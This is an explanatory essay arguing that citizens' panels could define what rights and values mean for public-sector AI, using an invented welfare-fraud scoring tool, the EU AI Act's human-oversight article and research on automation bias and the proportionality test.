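# Public deliberation as a way to define the rights and values that public-sector AI must uphold

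## Government AI, the duty to oversee it, and what that duty leaves undefined

Public deliberation about government AI is a way to decide what officials should protect when they use AI. A public body invites residents, usually picked by lottery, to learn about a use of AI, discuss it and say what rights and values such as privacy or fairness should mean in practice. Supporters see it as a way to fill a gap in existing rules. Lawmakers in many countries require public bodies to ensure that their AI respects people's rights, but they seldom specify what that involves in a given case.

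An invented example illustrates the gap. A city receives more welfare applications than its staff can check by hand, so it buys software that compares each new application with past ones and scores how likely it is to be fraudulent. The applications with the highest scores go to a caseworker, who can dismiss the flag or open an investigation. During an investigation, the city requests bank statements and rent contracts, may visit the applicant's home, and withholds payment until the investigation ends. Some of the flagged applicants have lied, some have filled in the form wrongly, and others have done nothing wrong but have data similar to that of people who did.

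The tool is an example of public-sector AI, meaning software that a public body uses in its decisions or services to predict, score, recommend or generate text. A chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions also counts. Formal oversight means the checks that law or official policy requires for such software. These can include an assessment before the city switches the tool on, an approval, human review of individual decisions, audits, and an entry in a public register. An overseer is any person or body responsible for one of these checks.

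Overseers differ in when they act. The city's caseworker can dismiss a flag before it affects the applicant, so she may change the outcome. Legal scholarship calls this first-degree oversight. An auditor who reviews the tool's logs at the end of the year, or an official who hears an applicant's complaint, can only correct a decision after the fact, which is second-degree oversight. If the city let the software open investigations by itself, nobody would review a score before it affected the applicant. Human judgement would still shape the outcome, because somebody had to set the score above which an investigation starts. All of these people need to know what they are looking for. The caseworker needs some idea of when a flag is bad enough to dismiss, and the auditor needs to know what pattern in the logs would count as a breach of anyone's rights.

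### What overseers must do under European law

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, includes a duty of human oversight. The city's tool would very probably count as "high-risk" under the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe nearly the same case, in which a system looks for signs of fraud in benefit applications and flags some for further investigation by a human case handler. The Commission reasons that a flag determines who faces extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal, and so affects access to the benefit even though a person assesses the claim. The Act exempts fraud-detection tools from its high-risk rules on credit scoring but contains no such exemption for public benefits. Its *Recital 58*, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, also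 notes that people who apply for benefits typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities.

The oversight duty is in Article 14, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the final text, with amendments up to 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies or bodies that develop high-risk systems, must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider builds some measures into the software and identifies others for the deployer, here the city, to carry out.

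Article 14 also lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do. They must understand its capabilities and limits well enough to spot malfunctions, and stay aware of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must be able to interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular situation, and stop the system.

Every item on Article 14's list concerns the overseer's understanding or control of the tool, rather than the content of the rights at stake. Suppose the tool flags a woman who has moved house four times in two years. The caseworker knows that the tool gives weight to frequent moves and is sometimes wrong, and she can dismiss the flag, so she has what Article 14 requires. But the caseworker still has to decide whether frequent moves are an acceptable reason to delay someone's rent money, given that people who leave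 a violent partner or lose a tenancy also move often. Article 14 contains no test for making that decision or for telling when a right is at stake.

The lawmakers were exact about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where other law may treat the double check as disproportionate. But the rule only sets how many people must check whether the system has found the right person, which is a question of fact. It doesn't help a caseworker judge whether a reason is fair, which is not.

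Courts, anti-discrimination law and guidance outside Article 14 supply part of what the article leaves undefined. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guide to Article 14 with a section on risks to fundamental rights. The European Commission has a method for EU-funded AI researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). Users of the method give no numeric scores and do not average across rights, so mild harms to some rights cannot hide a grave harm to another. The scale helps to organise these judgements, but somebody still has to decide, for example, whether three weeks without money is a mild or a severe harm to a family.

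As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind the city. A 2026 EU regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's high-risk rules but did not change the wording of Article 14. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefit decisions and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* both list these dates.

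The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the engineers and officials who write the standards will in effect decide part of what the law means. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, covering quality management. Until the others appear, providers, cities and individual caseworkers will have to work out for themselves what adequate oversight is.

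### What happens when people oversee algorithms

Article 14 is one of many policies that require human oversight. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child protection. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress human discretion. Canada's federal government, for example, requires a human to make the final decision whenever an automated system has a high impact on people. The remaining seven go further by calling for "meaningful" human involvement, to rule out officials who simply approve the machine's answer without scrutiny.

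Green argued that these policies have two flaws. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require, and because policymakers assume they can, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt tools they should have rejected.

His evidence for the first flaw comes from experiments and the field. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who does next to nothing. Giving that person real discretion often doesn't help. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, regularly overrule risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the tool would have released, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias without removing it,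 and explanations of how a tool reached its answer can even increase people's trust in wrong answers. In at least one case, however, human oversight did help. Staff who used a screening tool for child neglect reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of its errors.

The seven policies that call for meaningful oversight bear most directly on the question of definitions. Green found three recurring components in them: the overseer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on the score. But he found no standard for judging whether a given arrangement is meaningful. He allowed that this could be reasonable, since many legal standards take their meaning from context. His deeper criticism was that governments adopt algorithms to make decisions consistent and then add human review to keep them flexible, without policymakers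 having confronted how much of one they would give up for the other.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when they sentence offenders, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to consult a score that may never change a sentence, and the court did not tell judges whether or when a score may change one.

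The second flaw Green identified is that human oversight can shift blame onto the people who use a system. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used it, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers had been careless, but they had not chosen the system. Green added that even a perfect overseer could not fix some tools. If people object to a tool because it expands surveillance or deepens inequality, catching its errors does not address their objection and may make the tool harder to oppose. He proposed that agencies justify each tool in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it.

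Green wrote before the EU settled the final text of its AI Act, and many of the studies he relied on tested older and simpler software than public bodies can buy now. Article 14 is partly meant to ensure that overseers restrain a tool that discriminates, but the studies provide little evidence on whether they do.

In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested that in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood in for performance at work. They also played a game in which they received money, saw it triple, and chose how much to send back, which stood in for repaying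 a loan.

The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality and was less accurate, at about 85 percent compared with 91 or 92 percent for the generic AI.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in the two countries chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 worked without AI, 474 saw recommendations from the fair AI and 477 saw recommendations from the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had really done. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told people with the fair AI that relying on it would not.

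Participants followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Even when an AI clearly graded one applicant above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, but this was enough to change who got the job or the loan. Without AI, participants favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair AI removed the bias against men, while the generic AI turned it into a bias against women. The generic AI also pushed choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce the bias against them. Participants' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices just as much with an AI as without one.

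So the human check failed both because people let some of the machine's discrimination through and because they added their own to advice that had none. The setting limits how far this applies to the city, since the participants worked in companies rather than government, chose between strangers on a screen, and earned a few euros each.

Afterwards Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and held small workshops with them. The volunteers, all professionals, saw themselves as representatives of their employer and put the company's interests first when these clashed with their own view of fairness. They complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well, and they asked for more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*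 (2025), a summary for a general audience, repeats this request as a recommendation that decision-makers be given guidelines on when and how to override. Although it comes from only 13 people, the request is sensible and is the closest thing in this research to a direct call for better-defined standards.

### Would better definitions help?

Green's survey and the Commission's experiment support the view that overseers often fail, and that they work without agreed standards for when to step in. Neither study shows that the lack of standards causes the failures. No group in the experiment received a rule for overriding the AI, so the experiment did not test whether a rule would have made a difference.

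If automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the AI, a clearer account of what to check for will probably not remove it. The participants with the generic AI knew that it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the other participants followed the fair one. Most of them would also have earned more by always following the AI's advice than by trusting their own judgement. A caseworker with a monthly target and a hundred open files may also have reasons to leave a flag in place, and a well-written definition of fairness will not remove those reasons.

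The stronger argument for better definitions comes from decisions that must be made before a caseworker handles any application. An auditor who finds that the tool flags single mothers twice as often as other applicants cannot report a breach until someone has decided what difference is too large and what would justify it. The city council cannot sensibly decide whether to buy the tool without a view on how many honest applicants it may delay for each fraud it uncovers. Someone also has to decide whether the software may consider an applicant's changes of address, family ties or neighbourhood at all. These decisions determine much of what the caseworker later sees. At present they tend to fall to whoever configures the software, who has no particular standing to make them on behalf of a city.

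### Deliberation and citizens' panels

Legislators, judges, professional experts and officials already supply some of the missing content. The proposal is that ordinary residents should supply some of it too, through public deliberation, where they learn about an issue, exchange reasons with each other and reach considered conclusions. Governments usually hear from the public in other ways, each of which does something that deliberation does not.

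A poll that asks a thousand residents whether the city should use AI to catch welfare fraud gives a good picture of opinion that day. But most respondents will never have heard of the tool, and they answer alone, in seconds, without hearing about the case of the woman who moved four times.

In a consultation, the city publishes its plan and invites comments. Anyone may respond in as much detail as they like, including welfare applicants and the groups that represent them. But only people who heard about the consultation and had the time respond, and they don't have to answer one another. Federal agencies in the United States use this kind of consultation, called notice and comment, when they make regulations. They must publish the proposal, take comments and explain how the final rule responds to them. Green suggested extending the procedure to government algorithms.

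An election has more authority than any other method, because every adult citizen may vote and the result is binding. But elections are poorly suited to settling details. Voters choose a party or a mayor for positions on housing, policing, taxes and much else, so electing a new mayor does not decide how long an honest applicant may have to wait for her money after being wrongly flagged.

Public deliberation usually takes place in a citizens' panel, a group of residents chosen by lottery, a method called sortition. Organisers usually adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and education, because people who accept an invitation tend to be older and better educated than their neighbours. Larger panels are often called citizens' assemblies and smaller ones citizens' juries, though usage varies. The members hear from and question specialists and people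 with a stake in the matter, discuss the issue in small groups with a facilitator, and write down their recommendations and reasons. In most cases they advise, and elected politicians or officials decide. A panel in the city might work out which facts about a person the tool may never use, or how much delay to honest applicants is too much, but it would not review individual applications. The city would then have to decide what to do with the panel's answer.

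## Rights and values: what the law already settles and what citizens could define

Human rights, anti-discrimination and data protection laws already bind the city, and a citizens' panel on the city's tool could not override them. What the panel could usefully define depends on how much these laws leave open, and legal scholars disagree about that. Some think human rights law already contains most of the standard that overseers need. Others think it gives general direction but leaves many of the decisions to be made.

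### Rights, values, preferences and red lines

People who object to the tool can be making quite different kinds of claim, even when they use the same words.

A right is a claim that a person holds against others or the state. A legal right is one that a court or other authority can enforce. For example, if the tool gives women higher fraud scores because they are women, a woman it flags can sue the city under anti-discrimination law, and a court can order the city to stop.

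A moral right is a claim that a person holds whether or not any law supports it. Suppose an honest applicant gets her money three weeks late and has to pay her landlord a penalty. Many people would say the city owes her the amount of the penalty, even if no law entitles her to it. Human rights can be both moral and legal. *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* (Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna, 2019) describes them as basic moral entitlements that everyone has because they are human, and notes that governments vary in how far they make them enforceable.

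A value is something a society considers worth pursuing or protecting, such as fairness, whether or not the law protects it. Careful use of public money counts in favour of the tool, while solidarity counts against it if residents take solidarity to mean treating people in hardship as neighbours rather than suspects.

A preference is something a person wants. An applicant may prefer to get the city's questions by text message. The city has a reason to text her, but it doesn't normally wrong her by sending a letter instead.

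A red line is a use of AI that is ruled out no matter how beneficial or accurate it is. Residents might insist that the tool never read applicants' private messages, even if the messages would reveal more fraud than any other data. Lawmakers can draw red lines too. In *UN Global Digital Compact*, the digital rights group Access Now welcomed the UN General Assembly's warning that certain uses of AI are incompatible with human rights. The group also complained that the EU's AI Act has too many exceptions and fails to ban the most dangerous uses.

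A resident who says "I don't want the city looking at my bank statements" could mean one of three things. She may believe that privacy law forbids it, which a lawyer can check. She may find it unpleasant but tolerable. Or she may object no matter how much fraud the statements would reveal. Because a majority may override a preference but not a legal right, the other panel members need to know which she means, and they can find out only by asking for her reasons.

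### The case that human rights law already supplies the standard

Yeung and her co-authors wrote when technology companies were publishing their own codes of AI ethics. They complained that "AI ethics" had become "an empty vessel" that anyone could fill as they liked. They argued that human rights law was the most promising alternative, for four reasons.

Human rights rest on a widely shared commitment to the equal dignity of every person. Respect for them is part of what makes a state a constitutional democracy, whereas most ethics codes aren't written for any particular kind of society. Human rights law also includes a method for handling conflicts. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, a government may restrict free expression to protect privacy, but only if a law provides for the restriction and it goes no further than necessary. Most ethics codes don't mention that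 their principles can conflict, and those that do offer little guidance beyond consulting an ethics expert. Courts and other institutions also uphold human rights. People can complain and obtain a remedy, and the accumulated rulings guide later cases.

Jones, in a paper for Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, takes a similar view and answers the complaint that human rights are too vague to guide AI. When the UN Human Rights Committee considers a restriction on a protest, it first establishes whether the government has interfered with the right of assembly, then whether the interference was lawful, and whether it was necessary and proportionate to a purpose that the treaty allows. Governments have some discretion in how they implement rights, which European lawyers call the margin of appreciation, but the amount depends on the right. They have none over torture or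 slavery, a little over general bans on protest, and more over penalties for protesters who deliberately disrupt ordinary life. Jones also thinks human rights law permits facial recognition if the system is properly constrained and there are good security reasons for it.

This position is strong where courts have already defined the terms. *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, a law journal article, recommends human rights law as an authoritative source of definitions for contested terms such as fairness and equality. Judges have spent decades working out what counts as discrimination, and a panel that meets for a few weekends is unlikely to improve on their basic definitions. If the tool scored applicants by ethnic origin, the city would need legal advice before consulting a panel.

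Supporters of the human-rights-first position also want to involve the public. Yeung and colleagues want designers of high-risk systems to consult affected groups and the general public early on, which they expect to make the rules more legitimate and reveal design flaws. If the risks to rights are high, designers must change the system until the risks are tolerable, taking people's concerns into account. But the legal method for resolving conflicts would still determine what "tolerable" means. Jones describes human rights as "necessary but not sufficient", a baseline to which lawmakers and others may add new rights or ethical safeguards.

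A recent British inquiry suggests that a country can have human rights law and still protect people poorly from AI. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) in September, with Yeung as its special adviser. It called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Many laws may apply to an AI system and many regulators handle some of the harms, but no regulator coordinates the work, so people can be harmed and get no redress. The committee called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. These proposals mainly address gaps in coverage and enforcement, which Parliament and a regulator would fill. The inquiry therefore supports clearer rules but does not show that citizens should write them.

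### What human rights law leaves open

In *Beyond a Human Rights–Based Approach to AI Governance*, legal scholar Nathalie Smuha defends human rights as a basis for governing AI but argues that they are not enough by themselves. She considers the criticisms that human rights are too Western, individualistic, narrow and abstract, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) sets out her replies. Countries from across the world agreed to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so it was not simply a Western imposition. Protecting individuals also benefits society, because free, healthy and educated people are better able to contribute to it. Most rights also allow limits for the good of others. Rights originally governed how the state treats individuals, but states increasingly enforce them against companies too. Because rights are abstract, courts can apply them to situations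 nobody foresaw.

Smuha acknowledges that someone has to interpret an abstract right each time it is applied, and that different interpreters may reach different results. She concludes that human rights give AI governance a direction, but that lawmakers still need to turn them into concrete rules where appropriate and make sure that someone enforces them. She also considers a wide public debate necessary to keep the rules in line with a society's democratic and cultural norms. In the city, the right to private life means that officials need a good reason to demand someone's bank statements, but it does not determine how high a fraud score must be to count as a good reason.

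The Global Solutions Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence Needs an Ethics Framework* gives another example of this difficulty. If a company or a state puts up a notice that it collects data in a public place but does not ask for consent, reasonable people disagree about whether it has interfered arbitrarily with the privacy of passers-by. The article concludes that a human rights approach needs institutions for broad and inclusive deliberation about what rights mean. It adds that human rights cover basic needs but give little guidance on how much inequality a society should accept. A city that investigates one in eight welfare applicants and almost none of the businesses that receive its grants may not violate anybody's rights, but residents could still think it unfair.

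Conflicts between rights also cause disagreement. The United Nations University's *Human Rights and AI Ethics* argues that human rights give clear answers in easy cases, but that people have to turn to moral and political philosophy when one right conflicts with another. Courts routinely resolve such conflicts, as Yeung and Jones would point out, but their method includes at least one step at which the judge must decide how much each interest matters.

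Some legal scholars therefore propose assessing an AI system's social and ethical effects separately from its effects on human rights. A system can be technically feasible and lawful and still be unacceptable to the people who live with it. For example, a city might fill a district with sensors and comply with every privacy rule, but residents might still not want to be monitored so heavily. Human rights vary somewhat between countries, but values such as solidarity and the common good depend much more on the community. *Cultural Differences as Excuses* (2020), a philosophical commentary, argues that even the human rights approach has to take cultural values into account.

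A checklist is a poor tool for this separate assessment. Officials can answer a question about privacy by looking up legislation and court rulings, but no agreed text defines solidarity, so somebody must first find out what the community means by it. Experts can help, but they cannot decide for the community what it values. Keeping the two assessments apart also protects the law, because staff may come to treat non-discrimination as an aspiration rather than a binding duty if the city files it under "ethics".

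### Making a general norm specific

Specification means making a general right or value precise enough to settle a particular kind of case. The idea comes from the philosopher Henry Richardson's *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990). It became popular in medical ethics, where principles such as respect for a patient's autonomy were too general to guide doctors. Existing methods included deducing an answer from the principle, which is difficult when it is so abstract, and weighing competing principles by intuition, which Richardson considered arbitrary.

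*Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) lists Richardson's three conditions for a genuine specification. A panel might start from the norm "Tell people why the city is investigating them" and turn it into "Tell people why the city is investigating them, in writing and in plain language, before asking them for any documents."

- Anything that satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the old one. A city that sends the letter has told people why it is investigating them, so the panel's version passes.
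- The new norm must add substance, such as who must act, when, how or towards whom. "Tell people why, unless it is inconvenient" fails, because it only creates an exception.
- The additions must be relevant. A requirement to print the letter on blue paper fails, because the colour has nothing to do with informing people.

The first condition is easy to break by accident. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006), an article on medical ethics, recounts an error that Richardson found in a leading textbook, which offered "follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant" as a specification of respect for autonomy. An advance directive is a document in which patients say how they want to be treated if they can no longer decide. But a patient may change her mind without updating the document, and a doctor who follows it then fails to respect her autonomy. A panel could make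 the same mistake by replacing "tell people why" with "publish the tool's source code", because the city could publish all the code and the applicant would still not know why the tool had picked her.

Specification can also run from the particular to the general. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, Richardson describes how people revise a principle when it conflicts with a firm judgement about a case. Panel members might begin with the principle that frequent changes of address justify an investigation, then rewrite it after learning that the woman who moved four times in two years was escaping a violent partner. Richardson also thinks that people who disagree can often reason their way to a principled compromise, because their moral commitments are open to rethinking.

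*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* objects that specification conceals the weighing it was supposed to replace. Someone has to weigh competing considerations to write the new rule, but the rule does not show how they did it. An official who later reads "wait no more than five days" cannot tell what the panel gave up to get five days, or whether it would choose the same number if fraud doubled. A panel can reduce this problem by publishing its reasons, and the interests it decided against, along with the rule.

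*Brevi riflessioni sullo specificazionismo morale, e i suoi limiti* (2025), an Italian article on Richardson's model, finds it useful for clearing up apparent conflicts but less effective in hard cases. Furlan's main objection is that no finite set of rules can cover every morally relevant combination of facts. He also borrows a point from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that language always leaves rules somewhat open, so people need judgement to apply them. These are good reasons not to expect a panel to write a rulebook that replaces the caseworker's judgement. They matter less for the software's settings, which the city chooses once for thousands of people.

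### The proportionality test and the fraud threshold

Absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions. Many others, including the right to private life, are qualified, so the state may limit them for good reasons. Judges in many countries use a proportionality test to decide whether a limit is acceptable. They first establish that the authority has interfered with a right and that a law allowed it to. They then consider whether the limit serves a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim (suitability), whether a less intrusive measure would do (necessity), and whether the benefit justifies the harm (balance). Courts divide these steps differently.

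Suppose the city receives 10,000 applications, of which 300 are wrongful because the applicants are claiming money they know they are not entitled to. For simplicity, treat the other 9,700 applicants as honest, and assume that caseworkers investigate everyone the tool flags. The city can choose between two thresholds:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful applications found | 240 | 150 |
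| Wrongful applications missed | 60 | 150 |
| Honest applicants investigated | 970 | 194 |
| All applicants investigated | 1,210 | 344 |
| Honest share of those investigated | 80% | 56% |

The city chooses setting A. An honest applicant has to hand over her bank statements in an investigation authorised by law. She complains that the city has violated her right to private life.

The judge would probably find a legitimate aim quickly, since the European Convention allows limits on private life to prevent crime. This is a legal question, and the Convention's drafters made the underlying value judgement when they chose which aims to list. The judge would decide differently if the city's real purpose were to discourage people from applying.

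Suitability is mainly a question of fact. If the city investigated 1,210 applicants at random, it would expect to find about 36 wrongful applications. With setting A it finds 240, so the tool helps.

Necessity can also involve a value judgement as well as questions of fact. Setting B is much less intrusive, because the city investigates 194 honest people instead of 970, but it also finds 90 fewer wrongful applications. If the judge considers only alternatives that work equally well, setting B does not qualify. If an alternative only has to work well enough, somebody must decide whether finding half of the wrongful applications is enough. The judge might also ask why the city stops payments during an investigation. The city could keep paying and find just as many wrongful applications, although it might not recover all the money. Deciding whether that loss is acceptable is another value judgement.

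The balance step is a value judgement throughout, but it needs facts. If the city chooses setting A over setting B, it investigates 776 more honest people and finds 90 more wrongful applications, or about 8.6 more honest people investigated for each additional wrongful application found. The average for setting A is only about four. A city that reported only this average would understate by more than half how many more honest people are investigated for each additional wrongful application found by moving from B to A.

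Whether 8.6 is acceptable is a value judgement. Better data would make the figure more precise, and a better tool might lower it, but neither would settle that question. An economist could compare the money saved with the cost of the extra investigations, but including the honest applicants would mean putting a price on three weeks without rent money, which is also a value judgement. Two residents can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which setting to use. One who would accept up to five extra investigations of honest people for each extra wrongful claim should choose setting B, and one who would accept ten should choose setting A.

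Courts can make this judgement, and sometimes have to, but they usually allow authorities some discretion and might accept both settings. The law would then rule out the worst options and leave the city to choose among the rest. Courts also tend to act after somebody has complained, when the city has already chosen a threshold, and they usually see one applicant's case rather than all 776.

A panel could help the city make that choice. Its members could limit how many honest people the city may investigate for each additional wrongful claim it catches, or accept setting A only if the city keeps paying applicants while it investigates them. A court could still find that the city had acted unlawfully in a particular case.

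### What citizens may not alter, may specify and may add

The grouping below can change. When a court rules on an open term or lawmakers define it, a matter that citizens could once specify may become part of the legal minimum.

Citizens may not alter binding legal minimums. A charter written with residents of the Liverpool area, for example, includes a statement that it does not supersede legal duties. The minimums also protect applicants from a majority that might accept harms it does not expect to suffer itself. In the city, they include:

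- The ban on discrimination. A panel may not let the tool score people by ethnic origin, however accurate the scores would be.
- The right to challenge a decision and obtain a remedy. A panel may not abolish appeals to save money.
- Data protection law and, once they apply, the AI Act's rules on human oversight. A panel may ask for stricter rules, but these must respect other people's rights as well. If the city published the name of every applicant it flagged, the tool would be more transparent, but the applicants would lose their privacy.

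Citizens may specify what the law leaves open, including trade-offs between lawful options and the meaning of general terms:

- How many more honest people the city may investigate to find one more wrongful application.
- How long the city may withhold payment during an investigation.
- Whether the tool may use changes of address, family ties or neighbourhood, where the law permits this.
- How large a difference in flag rates between groups should make the city stop and investigate, even if a court might not find discrimination.
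- What a caseworker must do before the city can call a human review "meaningful".

Citizens may add values and protections that go beyond the law:

- Solidarity. Residents might ask the city to look for people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied, as well as for people who should not receive them.
- Equal scrutiny of rich and poor. The city could check business grants as strictly as welfare applications.
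- Further red lines, such as a ban on reading applicants' social media posts.
- New entitlements, such as compensation for honest applicants whose money arrives late. The city may be able to grant this as a matter of policy, but it usually takes lawmakers to create a right that courts will enforce. Shany, a legal scholar, takes a gradual approach to new rights in a white paper on AI. He notes that existing rights to equality and privacy already apply to AI systems, and recommends that any list of new AI rights begin as informal, non-binding norms.

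## The argument for letting deliberating citizens define these values

A panel could choose the city's fraud threshold, but so could the council, the welfare office or the company that sells the software, and any of them would probably do it faster and more cheaply. The argument for asking a panel comes from political philosophy and has five steps:

1. The law leaves real value choices open when a public body uses AI.
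2. A public body that imposes such a choice on people must be able to justify it to them.
3. Officials, vendors, experts and opinion polls cannot supply that justification alone.
4. A representative group that has learned about the issue and exchanged reasons shows what the public would think under good conditions.
5. The group's conclusions should therefore help to set the standards that overseers apply.

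The conclusion needs all four steps before it, so a critic has to defeat only one.

### The law leaves real choices open

Like the fraud threshold, the choice of a fairness measure is open. Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020), in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, discuss COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Officials who use it may care most about accuracy, while defendants may care more about how often it labels harmless people as dangerous. The researchers treat these as competing political interests. They see no universal standard that could settle the disagreement, so they do not look for one right measure.

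The same problem arises in the city. Suppose the city uses setting A, which flags more people than setting B, and an auditor compares applicants who moved house in the past year with everyone else:

| | Recent movers | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrongful applications | 120 | 180 |
| Wrongful applications found | 96 (80%) | 144 (80%) |
| Honest applicants investigated | 188 (10%) | 782 (10%) |
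| All applicants investigated | 284 (14%) | 926 (12%) |
| Honest share of those investigated | 66% | 84% |

Honest applicants in both groups run the same 10 percent risk of being investigated. But a flag is much weaker evidence against someone who has not moved, since 84 percent of the investigations in that group concern honest people. The city could raise the threshold for people who have not moved until flags were equally reliable in both groups, but honest movers would then run a higher risk than other honest applicants. As long as wrongful claims are more common among movers and the tool makes mistakes, the city cannot equalise the risk to honest people, the share of wrongful claims it finds and the reliability of a flag between the two groups at the same time.

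An engineer can calculate every row of the table, but those calculations don't determine which row the city ought to equalise. Anti-discrimination law would narrow the options if the two groups were men and women, but it will often provide little guidance on people who have recently moved.

### Public power needs reasons that people could accept

Someone who dislikes a bank's fraud checks can sometimes change banks, but a family that needs welfare has only one place to apply. Several philosophers hold that those who have this kind of power over others owe them reasons. Joshua Cohen considers a decision legitimate if free and equal people could agree to it after reasoning together. Jürgen Habermas argued that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a rational discussion. John Rawls argued that because citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and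 morality, the state should justify its power, at least on basic matters, with reasons that people of different convictions could reasonably accept. He called this public reason, and others have since extended it to everyday decisions by officials and algorithms.

Suppose the woman who moved four times asks why the city has stopped her payment, and the city replies that the software found a pattern among past applicants. She may doubt that other people's behaviour is a good reason to delay her rent money. The city's explanation is a formality if its standards always prevail, but any applicant can veto any check if hers always do. Public reason offers common ground, such as protecting public money, keeping people out of destitution and treating honest applicants alike. If someone who lives off false claims loses income because of the tool, that isn't a valid objection to it, because nobody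 else has reason to accept it as one.

Critics object that no policy could win everyone's agreement. The usual answer is that people need only be able to accept the reasons for a policy, even if they prefer another one. This makes the requirement realistic but less decisive. The city could defend both setting A and setting B with reasons that everyone might accept. Public reason rules out some bad justifications, but the city still needs a way to choose among the good ones.

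A different objection is that only results matter. The philosopher Holm defends a similar view for medical referrals, where he thinks accuracy and fairness fully account for an algorithm's legitimacy. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, agree that results matter but think procedures also affect whether officials treat people as equals. They draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who wrote that people live under domination when others can set the conditions of their actions without giving them comparable power in return.

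Their evidence includes a 2019 experiment by Lee and others, in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make participants consider it fairer, but letting the groups discuss and change the result did, even though 80 percent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may have discovered that no better division was available. Because the participants were discussing their own shares, the experiment supports letting welfare applicants speak for themselves more than it supports letting two dozen other residents speak for them.

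### Officials, vendors, experts and polls

Many AI policies rely on a single human overseer. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, argued that this works when everyone shares the same goal. A pilot who monitors an autopilot knows that all the passengers want to land safely. For systems with broad effects on society, people must also agree on how to trade off values such as security and privacy, and on who gains and who loses. Rahwan called human oversight combined with this agreement "society in the loop".

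The city's caseworker is in the pilot's position when she notices that the software has confused two people with the same name. Everyone except a fraudster wants her to correct the mistake. But she has no shared goal to rely on if she has to decide how many honest people should wait for their rent money so that the city can recover more from dishonest ones.

Officials often make these choices anyway. Wielinga and Buijsman cite research on Dutch municipalities where civil servants introduced algorithms without a policy decision by politicians. These officials may know the service well, but residents cannot vote them out and may never learn that anyone made a choice. Vendors raise the further problem that they profit from the sale. Experts can describe what each setting would do. But in a speech summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia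 Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, said that experts can tell us what is possible but that we need public deliberation to learn what is desirable.

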